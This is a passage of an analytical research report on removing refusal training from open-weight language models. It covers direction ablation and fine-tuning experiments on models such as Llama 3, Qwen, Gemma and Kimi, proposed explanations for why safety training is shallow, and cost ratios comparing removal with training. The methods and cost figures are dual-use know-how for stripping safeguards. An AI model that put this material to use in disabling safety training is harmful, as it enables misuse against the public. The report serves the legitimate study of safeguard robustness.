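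The same edit did much less on prompts from public benchmarks, reducing cybersecurity refusals from 88% to 51%. Hadetskyi and colleagues found that the edited models complied with requests similar to those used to find the direction, but complied less as requests grew less similar. The 7% therefore makes the edit look more effective than it generally is. The 51% doesn't show that very large models resist removal, because the team was deliberately leaving most refusals in place. They report that versions of Kimi K2 that other people have edited to remove refusals refuse between 0% and 20% of requests in every category.

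The whole project used about 600 GPU-hours, an average of 25 per model, which covered six strengths of the edit for each one. Kimi K2 presumably needed more than the average. Even so, anyone who can rent eight large data-centre chips for a few days could remove refusals from a trillion-parameter model.

A model's size did not predict how much its refusals fell. They fell by 22.8 percentage points in Kimi K2 and not at all in Mistral-Large, which has about an eighth as many parameters. They fell by 38.9 points in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B but by only 1.4 in Qwen3-14B. Hadetskyi and colleagues suggest that the type of safety training is the best predictor, but they list the same type for both Qwen models. They also concede that other tools can remove Mistral-Large's refusals, though those tools remove them on every subject.

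### Whether newer models resist better

A developer of removal software reports that ordinary ablation works easily on older models but is often inadequate for the latest ones. If so, safety training may be getting harder to undo, perhaps because it spreads refusal across more of the network. Changes in architecture could also make ablation less effective, even if safety training has not improved.

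*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested the claim on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same developer, 9 to 23 months apart. Four pairs had between 22 and 32 billion parameters, and the fifth was smaller. Young applied three or four direction-based methods to each model, along with the developer's own alternative, which does not use a direction. The alternative searches for changes to the weights that make the model process harmful requests as it processes harmless ones, without changing how it processes the harmless ones.

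Each method had 100 trials per model. Young kept the version with the fewest refusals among those that stayed close to the original on harmless requests, then tested it on 972 harmful prompts not used in the search. An automatic judge decided which answers were refusals. The first three columns of figures below show the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points. The last column shows the lowest refusal rate that any method achieved in the main runs.

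| Older and newer model | Before removal | After direction-based methods (average) | After the optimising method | Lowest refusal rate, older → newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 | 3.9% → 14.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 | 26.6% → 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 | 3.6% → 10.8% |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 3.7% → 4.0% |
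| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 | 4.7% → 18.0% |

The changes range from −1 to +37 points with direction-based methods and from −26 to +34 with the optimising method, so removal did not become uniformly harder. The OLMo pair, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, fits the developer's claim best. Its two original models refused about equally often, but the direction-based methods left far more refusals in the newer one, while the optimising method did not. In the larger Qwen pair, only the optimising method did much worse on the newer model.

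The newer Qwen and Mistral models seemed more resistant partly because they already refused more often than their predecessors before anyone edited their weights. Once this initial difference is subtracted, the direction-based methods worked about equally well on both generations of Qwen, and better on the newer Mistral model than on the older one.

The results also depended on the prompts. Young had compiled 200 of the 972 prompts, all requests for malicious code, and took the rest from public test sets. The +4.7 in the table for Gemma is an average across both groups: after the direction-based methods were applied, the newer model refused 49 percentage points more of the malicious-code prompts than the older model did, but 7 points fewer of the public ones.

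The results also depend partly on chance, because these searches start from random choices. Young had the resources to repeat the searches only for the smallest pair. The refusal rate typically differed by about 9 points between the first and second runs, and once by 25. In the second run, the optimising method's 14-point difference between the two generations disappeared. Assuming the larger models vary from run to run about as much as the small ones did, only the increase for direction-based methods on OLMo is clearly larger than this variation.

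An auditor who tries only one method can also greatly overestimate a model's robustness. Gemma-4-31B refused 89.3% of the prompts before the simplest direction-based edit and 90.1% after it. The optimising method reduced the same model's refusals to 0.6%.

There were no human verdicts to check the judge against, and it counted only refusals. In the four larger pairs, a second classifier rated about 75% of the edited models' non-refusals as harmful. This stricter measure did not change the overall conclusion.

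### What a fixed search budget leaves out

These percentages measure how many refusals remain after a fixed amount of effort, not how much effort a determined attacker would need to bring refusals down to an acceptable level. If 100 trials leave one model refusing 5% of requests and another refusing 40%, the second model might reach 5% after another twenty minutes of searching, or only with a different method, or never.

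An attacker can do things the experiment did not allow, such as searching for longer, starting again from different random choices, or accepting a model that has drifted further from the original. They can also try every method and keep the best result, so the last column of the table is a better guide to risk than the averages. By that measure, refusals were somewhat harder to remove from three of the newer models, about as hard to remove from one, and much easier to remove from another.

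Young also tested eight stripped models that other people had published, and four of them refused less often than the best version from the controlled searches. A public copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for Young's best version. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the model with the clearest sign of resistance, the figures were 0.7% and 10.8%. These copies differed more from the original models, but their average scores on ability tests were within a point of the originals' scores. Young therefore treats the refusal rates left by the controlled searches as an upper bound, since a more persistent attacker should expect to do at least as well.

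For the four larger pairs, a search of 100 trials on one GPU took a median of 18 minutes with a direction-based method and 81 minutes with the optimising method. Even if removing refusals from a model of this size took ten times as long as the slower search, it would take only 13.5 GPU-hours.

Young left fine-tuning out of the comparison. A model that resisted every kind of ablation could still lose its refusals through fine-tuning, and someone who wants to remove them needs only one method that works.

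## Why removing refusals takes so little

Fine-tuning and ablation alter a model in different ways, yet either can remove most refusals for a few dollars. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which overlap and could all be partly true. Each implies something about what would make removal more expensive, so experiments can test them.

### The first few words of an answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Xiangyu Qi, who also led the ten-example experiments of 2023, and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens. They call this shallow safety alignment.

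Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, which began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers forced it to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", because text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making a refusal the most likely opening. The researchers found that the predictions of the chat and base models did differ most over the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and much less after that.

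The probability of a complete harmful answer is a product:

$$P(\text{answer}) = P(\text{opening}) \times P(\text{rest} \mid \text{opening})$$

Suppose safety training cuts the probability that a model begins to comply with a harmful request to 0.001, but leaves the probability that it then completes the harmful answer at 0.9. The probability of the full harmful answer is the product, 0.0009. If fine-tuning raises the first probability to 0.9, the product rises to 0.81 with no other change to the model.

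If this account is right, a few weight updates should be enough to remove refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama 2-Chat model on 100 harmful examples, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. They also found that the opening tokens caused the largest adjustments to the weights.

The same account may explain why training on harmless examples weakens refusals. The chat model had learned to open helpful answers with stock phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the harmless examples began with the answer itself. Training on them therefore sharply changed how the model began its responses, probably including its refusals. On two harmless datasets, the attack success rate reached 13.6% and 22.1% within ten updates, and rose only to 14.9% and 25.5% over more than 600 updates. Starting with smaller updates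 kept the rate below 4% on both datasets.

Qi and colleagues tested whether the opening tokens matter this much by penalising changes to the model's predictions during fine-tuning. With a strong penalty on the first five tokens and a weak one on the rest, training on the harmful examples raised the attack success rate to only 4.6%. With the weak penalty on every token, the rate reached 86.2%. This is good evidence that fine-tuning removes refusals mainly by changing how answers begin. Like mixing in safety examples, though, the penalty protects only hosted models.

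Shallowness can't be the whole explanation, however. Qi and colleagues also trained the model on 256 artificial examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. When they then supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model completed it harmfully 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. But fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still raised its attack success rate to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original model after the same fine-tuning. Safety training might work better if it included the examples that turn into refusals from the start.

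*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a stronger version of the same effect. Training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much in total as the standard method, and the difference persisted well into the answer. Staged training also made the models more robust when someone supplied the beginning of a harmful answer. But a person with the weights can do much more than supply an opening, as the 55.2% result shows.

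### Abilities left in place

Another explanation is that safety training adds a small change on top of abilities that remain intact. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) introduced this "wrapper" account. The researchers studied small models on artificial tasks, where they could trace what each model had learned. In one experiment, they trained a model to count the letter a in a string, then fine-tuned it to count the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a's and adding one. The model learned this shortcut, and when the researchers deleted 5 to 15 of its neurons, it went back to counting a's.

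Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found something similar with ordinary language. They used pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations to train GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to prefer the non-toxic ones. Its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, yet its weights barely changed. The components that promoted toxic words were still there, but the model's activations triggered them less strongly. When the researchers made just seven of these components easier to trigger, the score rose to 0.458, with no loss of fluency.

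If safety training works like this, the cost of removing it should depend on the size of the added change, not on how much the model knows. The fine-tuning experiments mostly fit this prediction, since a small add-on was enough to remove Llama 3's refusals and the model's abilities declined little outside mathematics.

Jain and colleagues found the change in a few neurons, whereas Lee and colleagues found tiny changes across all the layers. Lee and colleagues suggest that preference training spreads the change out because it penalises large departures from the original model. If so, the wrapper need not be a separate part that someone could find and delete, although it can still be easy to bypass. The parallel with refusals is loose, because GPT-2 learned only to swear less in Lee and colleagues' experiment, not to refuse anything.

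### A small share of the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights responsible for refusals in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat models. They scored each weight's importance to refusals and, separately, to ordinary answers, then removed the weights that mattered only for refusals. Removing less than 3% of the smaller model's weights raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%.

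Researchers broke each table of weights into simple components, known as ranks, and needed to remove fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%, to reduce refusals. After one such edit, the model complied with 71% of plain harmful requests and kept its average score of 58% on six ordinary tests.

Wei and colleagues had to distinguish a weight's importance for refusals from its importance for other tasks. When they simply removed the weights that mattered most for refusals, the score on ordinary tests fell to about 35%, so many of those weights also matter for other tasks. That score makes their most striking results less impressive, because they allowed scores as low as 50%, a substantial loss when a badly damaged model still gets 35%. They also counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if it was nonsense.

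If refusals depend on so few weights, protecting those weights should make removal harder. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing them while fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on harmless examples. With 100 examples, the attack success rate was 94% with nothing frozen and still 89% with about two-thirds of the weights frozen. Freezing helped only when they trained on as few as ten examples, where it cut the rate from 53% to 23%. (These rates are far higher than those in the 2023 experiments with harmless data, perhaps partly because of the phrase matching.)

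Fine-tuning apparently makes the model comply through pathways that bypass the frozen weights. The small share of safety-relevant weights therefore helps explain why a direct edit can be so small, but not why fine-tuning is cheap. The finding also comes only from Llama 2-Chat. Young notes that newer models may spread safety more widely, and that later layers can sometimes compensate for a component that an edit removes. Either could make ablation harder without making fine-tuning harder.

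### A pull back towards pretraining

Pretraining uses vastly more text than safety training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that this imbalance makes safety training easy to undo, and they call the tendency to revert elasticity. They treat a language model as a way of compressing its training data, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in less space. From this they derive a rule for how further training affects the model's fit to each earlier dataset. Roughly,

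$$|D_1| \times \Delta_1 = |D_2| \times \Delta_2$$

Here $|D_1|$ and $|D_2|$ are the sizes of the pretraining and safety datasets, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the changes in how well the model fits them. If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times as large as the safety dataset, a small disturbance changes the fit to the safety data about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. Their derivation depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, which they call its main theoretical limitation.

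They first tested whether training a model is harder than reversing the training. They saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers, which reverses the fine-tuning, produced a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by less than 1%. The error could also have been lower because the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

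They then trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, followed by up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. Safety also fell more steeply at first in larger models and in models with more pretraining. If these patterns held at larger scales, neither using a bigger model nor adding more safety training of the same kind would make the safety training harder to remove. But the largest model in the size comparison had only 7 billion parameters, and Hadetskyi and colleagues found no clear relation between size and the effect of ablation in models with up to a trillion parameters.

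Other results fit the theory poorly. If fine-tuning merely returned a model to its pretrained behavior, the model would comply about as often as the base model did. On the same 330 instructions, the base Llama 2 gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but the chat model reached 87.9% after six fine-tuning updates, so it had learned to comply as well as losing its refusals. Further training also doesn't always cause a rebound. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 7B assistant on three harmless datasets, its attack success rate stayed below 3%, though they used smaller updates than for Llama.

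Two later papers refine the idea of drift. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proposes that the examples furthest from the model's existing predictions do the most to return it to its behaviour before safety training. This would fit the large adjustments Qi and colleagues saw at the start of answers. According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), training on an unrelated task may at first barely change the weights in the directions that matter for safety, but later updates turn towards those directions. The turn would have to happen very quickly, since most of the damage on Qi and colleagues' harmless datasets came within ten updates.

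### Recognising harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues left open whether the refusal direction represents harm or only the act of refusing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that the two are distinct. Models' activations at the last token of the user's request clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. By the end of the full prompt, after the formatting that follows the request, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

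The researchers then added each direction to a model's activations while it processed a harmless request, and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

A reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that answering "No" to the question is different from refusing to answer it. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction might produce words of refusal without representing a decision to decline. The objection doesn't undermine their distinction between harm and refusal, but what the refusal direction represents is still unclear.

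If a model represents harm separately from refusal, removing refusals only requires breaking the connection between them. The internal signal of harmfulness should then survive, and Zhao and colleagues found that it was largely unchanged after they fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that this signal grows stronger as a harmful answer gets longer, although reading it clearly required inserting the formatting that normally begins a new answer. A model can therefore have a clear internal signal of harm throughout an answer and still complete it.

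*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) traces when a model's representation of moral content and its refusal direction form, using 25 checkpoints saved during the training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. The representation of moral content was nearly complete by the end of pretraining, and later training shifted it once without rebuilding it. The refusal direction was mostly new, with a similarity of only 0.155 to its closest counterpart in the base model, where 1 means identical. Removing this direction ended refusals on a test where the model had refused a quarter of requests, and changed a measure of moral judgement by only 0.02.

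In that OLMo model, about three-quarters of what drove refusals lay outside the representation of moral content. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that refusals are easy to remove when they draw on so little of what a model understands. Llama 3.1 8B fits this explanation less well. Its refusals seem to draw on moral content more broadly, which should make them harder to remove, but Volkov removed most of the refusals of its close predecessor, Llama 3 8B, with five minutes of fine-tuning.

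*HARC* (2026) describes a kind of fine-tuning, meant to counter jailbreaks, that links the harmfulness and refusal directions both in the request and throughout the answer. Someone with the weights could train the model further to separate the two directions again, so the method would raise the cost of removing refusals only if the link were hard to break.

### Hidden and absent abilities

All these explanations apply only if the model already has the ability its refusals conceal. Jain and colleagues tested how much this matters with small models that write children's stories. They trained some models on stories that included plot twists, then fine-tuned them in several ways to stop writing twists. A comparison model had never seen stories with twists. The researchers then trained all the models to write twists and used a classifier to count how often each model did. The table shows the models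 that started at the same level.

| Model | Before relearning | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then suppressed with larger updates | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Learned twists, then suppressed with smaller updates | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never learned twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Before relearning, counting the twists in their stories would not have distinguished these models. After 300 steps of relearning, the suppressed models had twist rates of 69% and 81%, compared with 44% for the model that had never learned twists. That model caught up only by 3,000 steps, and Jain and colleagues found that its predictions on stories with twists never became as accurate as those of the suppressed models. Nearly every percentage is a multiple of one-sixteenth, so the samples were probably small, and the exact figures matter less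 than the consistent gap.

A model can score low on a test of harmful requests because it refuses to use an ability it has or because it lacks the ability. In the first case, fine-tuning on a few examples of compliance can reveal the ability, because the examples only have to change whether the model uses it. A missing ability has to come from new training material, as with the copyrighted texts that Llama 3 had never memorised.

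Developers who filter hazardous material out of pretraining data rely on this difference. How much the filtering protects depends on how hard the missing ability is to teach. Learning to write a plot twist from scratch took about ten times as many steps, even though plot twists are easy for a model that already writes stories. Rare technical expertise would presumably take far more, and whoever trains the model would first have to obtain accurate material to train it on.

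## What the models cost to train, and the ratio

Volkov removed the refusals from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes on one chip. Comparing that with the cost of training the model requires a figure from the developer, and only some developers publish one.

### What developers have disclosed

Meta lists 6.4 million H100 GPU-hours for Llama 3 70B and 1.3 million for Llama 3 8B in the model card, the fact sheet that comes with the weights. Both figures cover pretraining only, on more than 15 trillion tokens of text. Meta gives no price, but at $2 per GPU-hour the larger model's pretraining would have cost $12.8 million.

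DeepSeek published a fuller breakdown in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour to get $5.576 million. Commentators often quote this as the price of building the model, although DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs.

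OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours to train and the smaller one almost ten times fewer. For 2026 models, first-hand figures come mostly from small projects. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports using about 250,000 GPU-hours, mostly on A100s, at an estimated cost of €500,000. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes training a model of about 2 billion parameters on gaming cards for less than $5,090.

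| Model | Chip | GPU-hours | Stages covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | H100 | 6.4 million | Pretraining |
| Llama 3 8B | H100 | 1.3 million | Pretraining |
| DeepSeek-V3 | H800 | 2.788 million | Pretraining, longer texts, post-training |
| gpt-oss-120b | H100 | 2.1 million | "Training run", without a breakdown |
| EngGPT2 | Mostly A100 | 250,000 | Full training pipeline |
| Puro-2B | RTX 5090 | 22,514 | Two training phases |

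Outsiders cannot audit these figures, but a similar project provides some support for Meta's. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists about 6 million GPU-hours for Apertus-70B, a Swiss model with as many parameters as Llama 3 70B and about as much training text. Its developers used H200s, which have more memory than H100s but do arithmetic at about the same speed.

Training costs are harder to find for the largest recent models. The summary and introduction of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) give the size of the V4-Pro model (1.6 trillion parameters) and the amount of training text (33 trillion tokens), but no GPU-hours or price. A table in Introl's *DeepSeek V4's 1-Trillion Parameter Architecture Targets Western AI Coding Dominance* gives a price of "~$10M (est.)" for a model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for any one token. The released V4-Pro has 1.6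 trillion, with 49 billion active, so the estimate describes a different model and can't be used as the training cost in the ratio.

A figure of $4.6 million for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, spread in the same way. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said the number was not official and the cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments were a major part of it (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

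### The ratio for Llama 3 70B

Volkov set the removal times beside the training cost of Llama-65B, an older model that would have kept one chip busy for more than 116 years. Meta's model card allows a comparison within a single model. Removal took 0.75 GPU-hours and pretraining took 6.4 million:

$$\frac{0.75}{6{,}400{,}000} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-7}$$

That is about one part in 8.5 million. For Llama 3 8B, removal took 5 minutes and training took 1.3 million GPU-hours, a ratio of about one part in 16 million. In dollars, $2.50 against $12.8 million is one part in 5 million. The dollar ratio is higher because Volkov's $2.50 is an upper limit, equivalent to $3.33 per GPU-hour.

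A second route to the ratio ignores chips and counts arithmetic. To process one token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic again. Training on $D$ tokens therefore takes about

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters. (In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, $N$ counts only the active ones.) This is the usual estimate when a developer has not published its GPU-hours. For Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, it gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, the same figure as in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That match is weak evidence, since Meta may have used the same rule. A better test is in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and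 Economics* (2025), where scaling formulas predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3, compared with the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported.

When the same model goes through both pretraining and removal, $6N$ appears on both sides and cancels, leaving the number of removal tokens divided by the number of training tokens. One of the datasets Volkov used had about 5,000 examples. If each was 300 tokens long, and the model saw each one once, then

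$$\frac{5{,}000 \times 300}{15 \times 10^{12}} = \frac{1.5 \times 10^{6}}{15 \times 10^{12}} = 10^{-7}$$

which is one part in ten million.

The two methods agree more closely than they should, because Volkov used an A100 and Meta used H100s, which can do about three times as much arithmetic per hour. The removal took the equivalent of 0.24 H100-hours, which lowers the ratio to about one part in 27 million.

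Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the assumed length of 300 tokens. At that length, the rule puts the removal run at $6.3 \times 10^{17}$ operations. An A100 at maximum speed could do about $8.4 \times 10^{17}$ in 45 minutes, so the chip would have needed to average 75% of its maximum. LoRA cuts the arithmetic by about a third, because the original weights aren't adjusted, which lowers the required speed to about 50%. Even that would be high, since Meta's chips averaged about 28% during pretraining by the same calculation. The removal run therefore probably processed fewer than 1.5 million tokens. One part in ten million is a reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate of the ratio, but the data don't support a more precise figure.

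The cancellation also means the ratio should not depend on a model's size if the amounts of text stay the same. The two Llama 3 models fit this reasonably well, since their ratios differ by less than a factor of two despite a ninefold difference in size. More pretraining text lowers the ratio even if removal gets no cheaper. The same 1.5 million tokens would be one part in 22 million of the text DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

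### Research before the final run

Before the final training run, developers run smaller experiments, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, has estimated how much of the computing budget goes to these activities.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies. MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their research computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. For OpenAI, Denain and Wu used Epoch's earlier estimate for 2024. They then estimated what each company had spent on the final runs of its released models, using this equation:

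$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

Peak speed is the chip's maximum number of operations per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip achieves in practice, and 3600 converts seconds to hours. For Llama 3 70B, the $6ND$ rule gives $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. With a peak speed of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second and 25% utilisation, the equation gives 7.1 million GPU-hours, which is within about 11% of Meta's count. At $2 per GPU-hour, the cost is $14 million.

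Denain and Wu did not know the utilisation or the prices, so they drew 50,000 random combinations from plausible ranges, mostly 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. They also allowed one quarter between the spending on a model and its release.

| Company | Research computing costs | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
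| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The MiniMax figure is the least certain. About 40% of the company's estimated training cost comes from one video generator, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's disclosure covers fees paid to outside computing providers but not the cost of its own hardware, so its research spending was probably higher than the table shows. The main text gives a utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, but the appendix gives 1% to 10%. The lower range would make reinforcement learning more expensive, which could matter for models that rely heavily on it.

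These estimates are also shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix errors or wait for the next run, so experiments account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending. The final run is well under half of total spending in all three estimates. Together with staff costs, this helps explain how DeepSeek could report a $5.6 million training run when developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions.

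### Ratios to research and to labour

Meta was not among the three companies Epoch examined. If Meta's final training runs took a similar share of its research spending, the wider denominator for Llama 3 70B would be 6.4 million GPU-hours divided by that share.

| Share assumed for final runs | Denominator (GPU-hours) | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (final run only) | 6.4 million | 1 in 8.5 million |
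| 22.6% (as at MiniMax) | 28 million | 1 in 38 million |
| 12.3% (as at Z.ai) | 52 million | 1 in 69 million |
| 9.6% (as at OpenAI) | 67 million | 1 in 89 million |

The choice depends on what the recipient would otherwise have to do. A company that already knows a working recipe would pay for little more than the final run, while one starting from nothing would also have to pay for the research. Most would fall in between because, as Denain and Wu point out, a competitor who learns what works from the leading companies can skip much of the exploration.

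Computing is only part of the cost of developing a model. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, examined four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the development cost, energy for 2% to 6%, and hardware for the rest. They also found that a training run costs about twice as much when priced at cloud rental rates as when calculated from hardware depreciation and energy, so the $12.8 million figure for Llama 3 70B may be too high for a company that owns its chips.

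A fair comparison should include labour in the cost of both training and removal, since adding it only to training makes the ratio too small. At $2 per GPU-hour and with the research shares above, the computing behind Llama 3 70B would have cost between $57 million and $133 million. Including staff, the total would be between about $80 million and $260 million. A first removal might take about $2,000 of labour. The ratio is then between one part in 40,000 and one part in 130,000, at least 65 times as large as any figure in the table. It is lower for someone who repeats a known method.

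### The missing figure for safety training

None of these ratios compares the cost of removing refusals with the cost of adding them. That would be the most direct measure of how much the two costs differ, but the published figures combine safety training with other work.

DeepSeek's 5,000 GPU-hours, worth $10,000 at its assumed price, cover all of V3's post-training. *EngGPT2* reports about 4,000 hours for fine-tuning and alignment together. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason, use tools and refuse requests in the same stage. Post-training can cost far more than DeepSeek's figure. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1 used 512 chips for three weeks, or about 258,000 GPU-hours, and cost $530,000. Much of that was presumably spent on training the model to reason.

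Computing may also be the smaller part of the cost. Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 on more than 10 million human-annotated examples, but its model card does not separate safety examples from helpfulness examples. The figure of 6.4 million GPU-hours excludes fine-tuning.

DeepSeek's breakdown allows a rough bound. If removal time grows with total parameters, removing V3's refusals would take about 7 GPU-hours on an A100. Even if all 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training had gone on safety, removal would take about 1/700 as long as the safety training, which is about 560 times the ratio to the whole training run. If only a tenth had gone on safety, the ratio would be about 1/70. These figures leave out labour on both sides and rest on an untested estimate of removal time, so the true ratio remains unknown.

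### What the recipient saves and what removal costs

The cost ratio mostly measures how much people save by starting from released weights. Someone who wants a model as capable as Llama 3 70B but without refusals can pay a few dollars to alter Meta's model instead of millions to train one. Meta makes the same point about carbon emissions in its model card, saying that others do not have to repeat the pretraining because it releases the weights openly.

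The ratio doesn't show whether the price of removal deters anyone. A would-be attacker compares $2.50 with their own budget and with what the altered model is worth to them, rather than with Meta's budget.

The ratio is a poor guide to whether the price of removal would deter people. If *Puro-2B*'s developers had trained their model to refuse harmful requests, and removing the refusals took 5 minutes, as it did for the larger Llama 3 8B, the ratio of removal time to the 22,514 GPU-hours of training would be about one part in 270,000. That is nearly 60 times as high as for Llama 3 8B, yet removal would cost less than 50 cents in both cases, a price that would deter nobody. If a defence raised the price of removal to $1 million on a model that cost $1 billion to train, the ratio would be only one part in a thousand, but the price would stop almost every individual.

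The distinction matters more as training gets more expensive. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the final training run for leading models had grown about 2.4 times per year since 2016. If that continued and attackers still paid the same amount to remove safety training, the ratio would fall by a factor of nearly 14 in three years. A developer who wants to know whether a safeguard deters people therefore needs to know how much money, time and skill it takes to remove.

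### Storing and running a stripped model

Running a model after removing its refusals also costs money, but for many models it costs little. OpenAI compressed gpt-oss-120b to fit on a single data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, which rents for about $2 an hour. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes, so it can run on a good home computer. Both are mixture-of-experts models, a design that reduces the arithmetic for each token but not the memory needed, since the computer still has to hold all the parameters.

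Kimi K3 is an example of how large the requirement can get. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, measured the model's files at 1,561 gigabytes, even though Moonshot AI stores most of the weights in about half a byte each. The files fit on an ordinary two-terabyte drive, and downloading them over a 100-megabit home connection would take about a day and a half.

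Running the model is much harder. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, reports that K3 barely fits on a machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200s. *Kimi K3*, the guide for a similar program called SGLang, lists 16 H200s or 32 H100s as alternatives. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more chips for serving many users efficiently, so a lone attacker could manage with fewer.

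Hyperstack rents a suitable set of 32 H100s for $64 an hour, or $1,536 a day and about $46,000 for a month of continuous use. One day costs more than 600 times what Volkov spent removing the refusals from Llama 3 70B. An individual could still afford an hour or two, but would have to load 1.5 terabytes of weights for each rental.

A single user would also waste most of that capacity. On 16 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, vLLM produced 118 tokens per second for one user, and 370 when a small model drafted text for K3 to check. If the 32 H100s matched the slower speed, an hour's rent would buy about 425,000 tokens, at roughly $150 per million. Moonshot AI charges $15 per million for the same model on its own service, with its refusals in place. Faster methods such as drafting narrow the gap. Serving many people at once narrows it further, so a group sharing one copy with the safety training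 removed would pay less per token than individuals who each run their own.

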